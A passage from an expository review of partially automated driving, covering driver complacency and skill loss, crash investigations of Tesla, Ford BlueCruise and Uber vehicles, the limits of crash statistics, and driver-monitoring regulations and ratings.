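| Complacency, with eyes off the road | 46 |
| Relying on it too much | 22 |
| Loss of skill, or discomfort in ordinary cars | 19 |
| Mind wandering or nodding off | 15 |
| Feeling like a passenger (two of them with Full Self-Driving Beta) | 12 |

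Almost as many people described complacency as described greater awareness. Both reports can be true. A driver freed from steering can look around more, and several said they now watched the cars beside them, but they may not also have been watching for their own car's mistakes.

Some of the misuse came from ignorance. One owner first used Autopilot on city streets because he had not realised it was meant for motorways. Others knew the limits and ignored them, out of curiosity or because the system seemed to work beyond them. Nordhoff's team distinguish these misunderstandings from knowing violations, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor. Better information might reduce misunderstandings but would not prevent knowing violations.

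Two drivers described incidents that closely resemble the Volvo experiments. One was talking to a passenger on a familiar road when the car failed to detect a large block of polystyrene and ran over it. Another hit some debris soon after getting Autopilot, and this corrected his mental model. He said the shock taught him that he was not a passenger.

The same people described Full Self-Driving Beta differently. They gripped the wheel, kept a foot near the pedals and compared the system to a learner driver. One counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. These drivers understood the software fairly accurately because they saw it fail so often. Owners of a smoother version would see fewer failures to learn from.

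The numbers in the table are not rates for Tesla drivers in general. Nordhoff's team recruited through online forums and social media, 91% of participants were men, and Tesla had given many of them early access because of their high safety scores. A single researcher sorted the answers into themes. The counts also include only people who brought a subject up, so more than 15 may have let their minds wander.

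In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reexamined 99 of these interviews to see how drivers understood their role. The drivers generally knew they had to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, and those who discussed responsibility accepted that it was theirs. Their behaviour was less consistent. In 28 interviews, drivers said their readiness to step in depended on which system they were using, and they were typically less ready with Autopilot.

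Suryana's team defined "knowledge" narrowly, using criteria from Tesla's instructions. A driver who knew the rule about hands on the wheel counted as knowing how to use the system, but might not have known that the car could miss a block of polystyrene. The people who crashed in Volvo's third experiment had been told both the rules and the system's limits.

### Names and beliefs

Drivers form beliefs about a system before they use it. In 2019 IIHS published a survey that asked more than 2,000 American drivers to judge Level 2 systems by name alone. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the four other names, including General Motors' Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving and Autopilot did not.

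In a later IIHS survey of regular users, from 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise ranked highest even though its name had suggested less to people unfamiliar with it. Its users may have drawn their conclusions from being allowed to take their hands off the wheel. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a modest name does little to prevent overconfidence once people have used a capable system for a while.

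### After-effects of automation

A driver may know what to do and still do it badly. Some changes in driving appear as soon as automation ends. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Skottke and colleagues had people drive by hand after travelling in an automated convoy, in which cars follow one another very closely. These drivers left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead and held their lane less steadily.

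People who have spent time close behind another car may come to see a short gap as normal, much as drivers leaving a motorway tend to underestimate their speed. This is not a loss of skill, since they could presumably keep a longer distance if they thought about it. The effect on following distance may also be limited to convoys, because a motorway system that keeps a generous gap doesn't expose drivers to short ones.

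After-effects still matter for takeovers because they are strongest when the driver most needs to perform well, but they are not evidence of what happens over months or years. Heikoop and colleagues mention Skottke's result, alongside the decay of unused skills, as a factor that could make a takeover harder after long use of a Level 3 system.

### Evidence from airline pilots

The closest thing to evidence on long-term use comes from aviation, which has had capable autopilots for decades. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying skills, including instrument scanning, were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised.

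The thinking skills needed for manual flight had held up less well. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds often wandered while the automation was flying had more of these problems. Following the flight mentally seems to have protected pilots from these problems more than flying by hand did.

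If drivers are like the pilots, they would still steer and brake competently after taking over from automation. They would have more trouble judging what the traffic is about to do, picking a gap or recognising that something is wrong with the car. A Level 2 driver who really supervises would keep more of these skills than a Level 3 driver who reads. At minute 25 of the trip, when a police officer is waving traffic round a crash, the driver mainly needs the abilities that the pilots had trouble with.

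The comparison with pilots is imperfect. Airlines select their pilots, train them at length and test them regularly in simulators. Motorists pass one test, often decades ago, so their skills could decline further than pilots' without anyone noticing. On the other hand, most motorists with automation still drive manually every day, whereas an airline pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight. Everyday driving also doesn't require anything like working out one's position from raw instruments.

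Casner's study also tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so it cannot show that the weaker pilots had once been better. Some may always have found navigation without a map difficult, or been more prone to daydreaming.

### Months and years in a car

The argument that car drivers lose skill over the long term is based largely on reasoning and self-reports. Heikoop and colleagues call the expected loss of skill a consensus and add that only regular practice would prevent it, which would defeat the purpose of automating the driving. But drivers whose cars automate only motorway driving still get some of that practice on local roads.

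The examples that Nordhoff and colleagues quote from the 19 Tesla users who spoke of losing skill are mostly about feelings. One driver found a road trip in a friend's ordinary car frightening and did not dare look away from the road. Another would not want to make a long journey without Autopilot. A third felt out of control going downhill in a traditional car, but blamed the lack of regenerative braking, which slows an electric car strongly when the driver lifts off the accelerator and has nothing to do with automated steering. These accounts are not direct evidence of lost skill, because none of the drivers had taken a driving test before and after starting to use Autopilot. Someone who is nervous and keeps their eyes on the road may be driving perfectly well.

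Discomfort could still turn a small loss of confidence into a real loss of ability over several years. People who dislike driving by hand will do less of it, and the lack of practice may make them more uncomfortable. This worry is reasonable but so far unconfirmed.

Evidence from interviews, short experiments and aviation does not show whether ordinary motorists lose skill over years of automated driving, or how fast. The month-long road studies near Boston do not answer the question either, because they measured where drivers' attention went and not how well they drove by hand. To find out, researchers would need to test people when they first get an automated car and again after a year or two, and compare them with similar drivers who bought a car without automation. The tests would have to cover hazards and decisions in traffic as well as steering, since Casner's results suggest that a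 test of steering alone could miss a decline in skill.

### People who learn with automation

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who learned to drive before automation could help them. Drivers in each of the Volvo experiments had held a licence for an average of more than twenty years, and the Tesla users were 43 on average. A new driver who has a Level 2 car from the first week has not yet built the skills that these experienced drivers could lose.

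British licensing law distinguishes between a skill that a driver has stopped using and one that the driver never learned. Someone who passes the test in an automatic may not drive a manual car, but someone who passes in a manual may return to one after twenty years of driving automatics, on the assumption that the skill is still there.

Someone who makes the forty-minute trip 450 times a year spends about 225 hours on the motorway and 68 on local roads. A new driver whose car handles the motorway from the start would miss nearly all of those 225 hours of practice. They would still learn to steer, brake and deal with junctions, but would have little chance to learn how traffic behaves at 110 km/h, including how to tell when a car in the next lane is about to pull out. New drivers' crash rates normally fall steeply in the first months of driving alone, so early experience teaches them something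 that the test does not.

Heikoop and colleagues, citing Tsapi (2015), warn that assistance systems may affect novices particularly strongly, but they do not examine this further. Although their count starts from a newly qualified driver, they consider only how that driver's skills might deteriorate. For many novices, the greater risk may be that these skills never develop beyond the standard needed to pass the driving test. Automation could also help novices by preventing crashes during their most dangerous months or by showing them a sensible following distance. Whether it does them more good than harm probably depends on how much they drive by hand in their first year.

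### Does unused behaviour become unavailable?

The Delft argument depends on the claim that drivers who do not use a behaviour cannot produce it when they have to take over. For steering and braking by experienced drivers, the evidence leans against this claim, because the pilots kept their manual skills with little practice and most motorists get more practice than that. The claim has better support for the thinking that goes with those skills, but that evidence comes from 16 pilots and shows a weakness rather than a decline. It is plausible that ordinary motorists lose skills over years and that novices never develop them. The second is perhaps more likely, but neither has been measured directly.

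The Volvo experiments suggest that drivers can fail to use a skill even when it has not decayed. All the participants had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the previous year, so they were in practice at steering round obstacles and would have done it out of habit in an ordinary car. With the automation on, they had to work out whether the car would do it for them, and some hit the bag before they had decided. In Rasmussen's terms, a skill had become a problem to reason through. Heikoop and colleagues predicted that shift, but they expected it to follow long disuse rather than appear after thirty minutes, as it did here.

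## Does the mismatch show up in crashes?

The drivers who failed to act in Volvo's experiments hit an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish. On public roads, drivers using Level 2 systems have hit parked police cars, lorry trailers and, in San Antonio in February 2024, a stationary Honda with a man inside. Investigators can often work out what the driver was doing in the seconds before such a crash, but they can't tell how many other crashes the same system prevented. Researchers need crash rates for that.

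### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but cannot regulate. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es. In San Antonio, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on a motorway at 9:48 p.m. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed in hands-free mode, and he was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station.

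| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warns the driver, who has looked away from the road for at least five seconds |
| About 12 seconds | The stationary Honda comes into clear view, 400 metres ahead on a straight, lit road |
| Between 15 and 5 seconds | A driver further ahead sees the Honda and changes lane to avoid it |
| 8 seconds | The car gives a second warning for the same reason |
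| 5 to 0 seconds | The driver looks mostly at the centre screen, with three brief glances at the road |
| 0 | The Ford hits the Honda at 75 mph (120 km/h); neither driver nor car has braked or steered |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The driver's last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. NTSB puts his total forward gaze in the last five seconds at 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The two figures would be consistent if 0.4 seconds was his longest single glance. Either total is very little time to work out that a car ahead at night is not moving. In a laboratory study that the investigators cite, people watched brief clips of traffic in which hazards were rare, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The driver-monitoring camera recorded him as attentive until the impact and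 gave no third warning, because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer.

The car was unlikely to stop by itself. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design, because at long range the sensors may misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car and make the car brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told investigators it would not expect current sensors to identify a stationary car with enough certainty to trigger braking at that speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A Level 2 driver has to watch for stopped cars anyway, but an owner whose car has braked for them at lower speeds could easily expect it to do the same at 75 mph.

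The investigators blamed distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. Navigation screens also distract people in ordinary cars, so the distraction alone doesn't show that BlueCruise contributed. The two warnings are better evidence, because each one means the driver had looked away for at least five seconds, which few people would risk while steering by hand. A car at 75 mph covers nearly 170 metres in that time. The investigators' conclusion is still an inference, because the driver declined to speak to them and they couldn't get the records for his second phone.

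The other crash is weaker evidence of a mismatch. At 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old using BlueCruise drove into two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both cars' drivers. She was drunk and had probably been using her phone. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when they aren't using automation, though BlueCruise did let her go that fast through the work zone with her hands off the wheel.

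Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a Level 2 system can work as designed and still depend on attention that the driver isn't giving. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019 in which some drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and alerts before launch.

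### A driver paid to watch

People paid to supervise the car can fail in the same way. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone.

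The test driver in the Tempe crash let her attention leave the road despite pay and a clear job description. Other test drivers have taken over from prototypes many times. The crash shows that a professional can lapse, but a single case can't establish how often professionals do so compared with private owners.

### What NHTSA found in 956 Tesla crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The closing document, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sets aside 489 and sorts the other 467 into three groups. A companion paper, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the full breakdown.

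| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 | 7 |
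| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

The 211 frontal collisions are the closest to San Antonio. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

- ten seconds or more in 19 crashes
- five to ten seconds in 40
- two to five seconds in 42
- less than two seconds in 8

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Participants in takeover experiments, many of whom had not been watching the road, typically acted within about three seconds. In a separate count of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

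NHTSA measured how much time the driver had in only about half of the 211 frontal collisions. In eight of those, the driver had less than two seconds, which may be enough to brake a little but often not enough to stop. The closing document goes a little further than these figures when it describes all 211 collisions as leaving an attentive driver enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

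The 111 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off are cases of mode confusion, because the cruise control stayed on after the driver cancelled the automated steering. None of them was fatal, and of the 55 that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

These figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers stop paying attention. A driver who looked up and braked in time would not be in the sample. Fridman's MIT data leave out harmless misses, and combining them with these figures would not give the miss rate either. The two datasets cover different drivers and roads, and neither counts all the failures that drivers had to handle. NHTSA also gives no comparable figure for manual driving, where people sometimes hit stopped vehicles without braking too.

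The results are still hard to explain if drivers were supervising properly. The drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, but most did little or nothing about hazards that had often been in view for several seconds. The same thing had happened in the first fatal crash with a Level 2 system, in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer. NHTSA estimated that the driver should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds.

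### The recall and the later investigations

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars in the United States with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent out new software with stronger warnings and changes to reduce mode confusion. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

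That percentage measures how many cars installed the update, not whether it works. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall itself. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. It also cites as a concern that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

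Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed. In roughly the last year before August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. These rates are not directly comparable, because NHTSA had only just begun to collect the later cases and not every car had the update from the first day. A fair comparison would also need the number of miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026.

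Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the subject of two further investigations:

- Poor visibility: NHTSA opened this investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It concerns whether the software notices when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. In March 2026 the regulator raised it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* mentions six more under review. Tesla's fix might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The regulator was still asking Tesla for data in July, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).
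- Traffic violations: this one dates from 2025 and covers 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws while using the system.

The visibility investigation concerns both the software and the driver. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to realise that fog may block the cameras' view. But a driver can see the fog without knowing how badly it affects the cameras.

Two crashes in 2026 show why a driver's account alone can't establish what the automation was doing. In June, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In October, a 22-year-old drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield,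 California, and hit a police car, seriously injuring two officers. He reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If he is right, the car failed to stop for a marked road closure and its monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

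Outsiders often can't check such accounts. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on, but the public versions of the federal records are redacted.

### Why crash reports don't rank the systems

Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA, such as those in which someone died or an airbag went off, if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten.

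Most of this gap could come from how manufacturers learn about crashes, since a manufacturer that hears about few of its crashes will look safe in the database. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the mobile network. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB got in touch.

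Tesla's records have gaps too. A damaged antenna or a poor connection can stop the data from arriving, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's network had missed. So investigators can use the reports to find crashes worth examining, but dividing the number of reports by miles driven or cars sold does not give a reliable crash rate.

### Do cars with Level 2 systems crash less?

Another approach is to compare cars that have a system with similar cars that don't, regardless of whether the system was on. IIHS did this with its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. Both studied Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMW group cars from 2013 to 2017 (IIHS, 2024).

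HLDI found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, with 8% fewer for the Nissans and 13% fewer for the BMWs and Minis. Adding partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction. But claims data do not include the type of road, so the many low-speed collisions elsewhere could mask a benefit on motorways.

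Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states to separate motorways from other roads and identify the crashes that partial automation might prevent. At first, her results for the Nissans seemed to favor the automation.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with cars without crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
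| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system | 62% lower |

Compared with unequipped cars, cars with adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and cars with ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, had 62% fewer. For every 100 such crashes in unequipped cars, that leaves 46 with adaptive cruise control and 38 with ProPILOT Assist, so the cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer than those with cruise control. Cars that combined ProPILOT Assist with lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than unequipped cars.

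Cicchino then found that the benefit was the same on low-speed roads as on motorways. Drivers use the system most on motorways and have little reason to switch it on on slower roads, where, below 37 mph, it centres the car in its lane only when there is a vehicle to follow. If the automation had caused the benefit, the benefit should have been largest on motorways, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably preventing crashes.

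Headlights are one possible explanation, because the differences were greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since other IIHS research found that better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, far less than the 44% drop in lane departures. People who pay for a premium package may also drive differently.

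For the BMWs, Cicchino could compare only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had a better system for preventing front-end crashes. She found no significant effect of partial automation on lane departure crashes on any type of road.

The studies give no good reason to call these systems a safety feature, but they don't show that the systems are harmless or useless either. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers use the system for 20% of their motorway miles and that it cuts or raises crashes by 30% during those miles. The overall motorway crash rate would then fall or rise by only 6%, a change that differences in headlights and owners could easily hide. The cars studied are also old, and newer systems may work better, or drivers may pay less attention when using them.

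### The manufacturers' own figures

Tesla and Ford know when their systems are on, so they should be able to do better. Tesla publishes the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot and without it. But it typically counts only crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. A fleet as safe as the national average could therefore seem more than five times safer if someone compared its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes.

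Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas under manual control avoids that problem but not the difference in roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways. In this invented example, the automation has no effect at all:

| | With automation | Without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on motorways, at one crash per 4 million miles | 90% | 30% |
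| Miles on other roads, at one crash per million miles | 10% | 70% |
| Average distance between crashes | 3.1 million miles | 1.3 million miles |

A company could truthfully report that its cars go more than twice as far between crashes with the automation on, even if the automation prevents no crashes. Drivers also tend to switch the system off before a confusing junction or roadworks, so many of the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

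Driver age can also distort the figures. Teenagers crash far more often than middle-aged drivers but seldom own a new Tesla, so a comparison with the national average would favour Tesla even if its software did nothing to prevent crashes. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot in use reduces this bias, but some remains if young drivers use Autopilot less than their parents do. A fair comparison would match road type, driver age, time of day and weather, and count the same kinds of crash on both sides.

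Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but the main doubt about Level 2 is whether they do. Ford's mileage is more useful evidence. In *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Dnistran reports the company's claim that it passed a billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026. Ford had reported three fatal crashes by the end of 2025, or 0.3 per 100 million miles. On all American roads, a little more than one person dies per 100 million miles.

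The figures that make BlueCruise look much safer are mismatched, because the miles run to autumn 2026 and the crashes only to December 2025. The rate would double with the half-billion miles that Ford claimed earlier. Hands-free BlueCruise also works only on motorways, which are safer than the average road, and Ford may not have heard about every fatal crash. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.9 per 100 million miles, even if the crashes and the billion miles matched perfectly.

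### The short record of Level 3

No published investigation seems to describe a fatal crash in a private car with a Level 3 system in control. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few people have had these systems and most have used them in slow motorway queues.

When no deaths have occurred in *N* miles, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the plausible death rate at 3/*N*. Suppose 5,000 owners each travel 1,000 miles a year with the system on, which makes 5 million miles in total. A year without a death would then rule out only rates above 60 per 100 million miles, around fifty times the American average. At that pace, it would take 60 years without a death to show that the rate is below one per 100 million. (The fleet is invented.)

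At low speed, a driver's mistakes are also less likely to cause deaths or serious injuries. NTSB cites an analysis of American crash data in which the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph, but less than 1% at 39 mph. The first Level 3 systems were limited to 60 km/h (37 mph). Even if such a car drove into a stationary vehicle without braking, it would seldom kill anyone. The lack of deaths is therefore weak evidence about whether people can take over at 130 km/h (81 mph), which the international rules now allow.

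It would be more useful to know how often Level 3 drivers fail to respond and the car has to stop by itself. Such stops usually cause no crash, so they don't appear in crash records, but manufacturers could count them.

### Crashes that did not happen

The investigations of Level 2 crashes are good evidence that the mismatch exists on real roads and can kill. Drivers have failed to act on hazards that were in plain view long enough for them to respond, in cars designed to rely on them to do so. But crash investigations don't capture the crashes that Level 2 systems prevent, for example by keeping a longer following distance. Without a count of those, nobody can say whether the systems cause more deaths than they prevent.

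The best way to find out would be for a manufacturer to enable a new Level 2 system in a randomly chosen half of the cars that have the hardware, then wait some months before enabling it in the rest. Comparing all crashes in the two groups, whether the system was on or off, would remove the differences in headlights, owners and roads. The manufacturer would need to learn of every serious crash in both groups. As of March 2026, no federal rule in the United States required cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on in a crash, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to introduce one.

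## Can design help drivers give more?

The camera in the San Antonio Ford recorded the driver as attentive until the impact, because a 0.2-second glance was enough to restart its timer. Ford could have chosen a stricter setting. Carmakers can also keep the driver involved in the steering, hand the driving back at planned intervals, show when the software's uncertainty is high, or train people before they use the software. All these remedies are meant to help the driver do the same job better. In the earlier formula, *U* = *f* × *m*, that means lowering *m*, the chance that the driver misses a failure, without changing the failure rate *f*.

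### From hands to eyes

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is attentive and able to respond. Older systems measure torque, the slight twist of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. This can detect that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking, and a driver who is watching the road with a light grip may still get a reminder. Newer systems add a driver-facing camera and software that works out where the head and eyes are pointing. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the test rules of a European new-car rating programme, covers both "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the whole head away from the road, and "lizard" movements, which a system that tracks only the head will miss because mainly the eyes move.

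International rules have also begun to cover drivers' eyes. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. Its original version requires the car to monitor both the hands and the eyes. The older rules covered only the hands, and Mütze (2024) calculates in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that they let a car travel two kilometres at 120 km/h with nobody holding the wheel.

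The table shows the longest time that each set of rules allows, counted from the start of the lapse.

| Lapse | First warning | Stronger warning | The car responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel, older rules | 15 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| Hands off the wheel, Regulation 171 | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Hands off but eyes on the road, Regulation 171 | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Eyes off the road, Regulation 171 | 5 s | 8 s | 18 s |

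The response in the last column has changed too. Under the older rules, the system switched itself off, which is dangerous if the driver is asleep. Regulation 171 requires the system to bring the car to a stop.

Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, welcomes the eye check but thinks five seconds is too long. At 130 km/h a car travels about 180 metres in that time. He cites a 2006 road study in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings sets a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, with 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Mütze wanted Regulation 171 to adopt that limit or lower it to two seconds.

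A shorter limit would not solve the problem seen in San Antonio. UNECE allows a look of as little as 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention, the same figure as in Ford's system, but it also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances. Euro NCAP's test for such glances is more exact. It counts drivers as distracted if they look away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, unless they have looked back long enough to take in the situation.

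The San Antonio driver would probably have met that definition. His two warnings came 21 seconds apart, and each followed at least five seconds of looking away, so he looked away for at least ten seconds out of 26. A system built to meet this test should have kept treating him as distracted from the second warning, eight seconds before the crash, despite his three quick glances at the road. He had just ignored a warning, so another might have made no difference. But Euro NCAP also gives points to cars that respond to distraction by making their emergency systems more sensitive, which doesn't depend on the driver responding to a warning.

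### What the ratings reward

The United States has no rule setting such limits, so the main pressure on manufacturers there comes from ratings. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. None was rated good, one (Lexus Teammate) was acceptable, two were marginal, and 11 were poor.

| Area | What IIHS looks for | Systems that met every requirement |
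|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notices when the driver isn't looking at the road or has no hand ready to steer | None |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third kind, or slowing down, before 20 | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency procedures | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help, and stays off for the rest of the drive | GM Super Cruise |
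| Safety features | Works only with the seat belt fastened and crash avoidance switched on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

In one test, the driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block the size of a phone in both hands. Lexus Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the 14 systems tested took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert at once.

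A fifth area, driver involvement, includes whether the driver has to approve lane changes. More systems did well here than in any other area, but GM's Super Cruise did not. It changes lanes without any driver input and stops centring the car when the driver steers. Although it had the best procedure for a driver who stops responding, it received a marginal rating.

These ratings describe the cars as IIHS tested them, and manufacturers can change the software afterwards. The two Tesla systems, for instance, were running software from before the December 2023 recall. The ratings also measure whether a car has features that ought to help, not how often its owners crash.

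Euro NCAP takes account of the danger that a better system may produce a less attentive driver. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives each car up to 100 points for how well it assists (*V*) and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged (*D*), then counts only the lower of the two:

*A* = min(*V*, *D*)

The total score is *A* plus up to 100 points for safety backup, such as stopping the car when the driver doesn't respond. If a car scores 85 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 75 for backup, its total is 60 + 75 = 135, which is graded "moderate". Better software that raised *V* to 95 would not change the total, but five more points for engagement would raise it to 140 and the grade to "good".

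A weakness of the engagement score is that monitoring makes up only a quarter of it. The rest is for clear information, clear displays and the way the steering responds to the driver, so a car that earned nothing for monitoring could still score 75 out of 100. Euro NCAP partly makes up for this in its separate star rating, where a car that offers assisted driving gets no points for driver monitoring unless it scores at least half marks for both monitoring and steering in the assisted-driving tests. According to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, alerts for distraction and drowsiness used to be worth two points in that rating, and from 2026 they are worth up to 25.

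The 2026 tests give no points for hands-on monitoring to systems that rely only on steering-wheel torque. They give a bonus to systems that lock the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour. It isn't clear how much drivers learn from lockouts, since one driver in the Tesla study near Boston was locked out 12 times.

The effect of reminders on where people look is better established. On Volvo's test track, drivers paid more attention to the road when the car gave reminders, and the Boston drivers learned to respond to Tesla's reminders sooner. But among the commuters in the Volvo S90s, IIHS notes that only the last group drove with the updated attention reminders, and that group was most often busy with something else. The updated reminders clearly didn't stop drivers from doing other things, but the group also differed from the others in other ways,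 so the result doesn't show that the reminders were useless.

### Attention that a camera cannot see

Gaze and posture are signs of attention, but a driver can look straight at a hazard and not understand it. Some of Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. UNECE admits in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver faces the road while thinking about something else.

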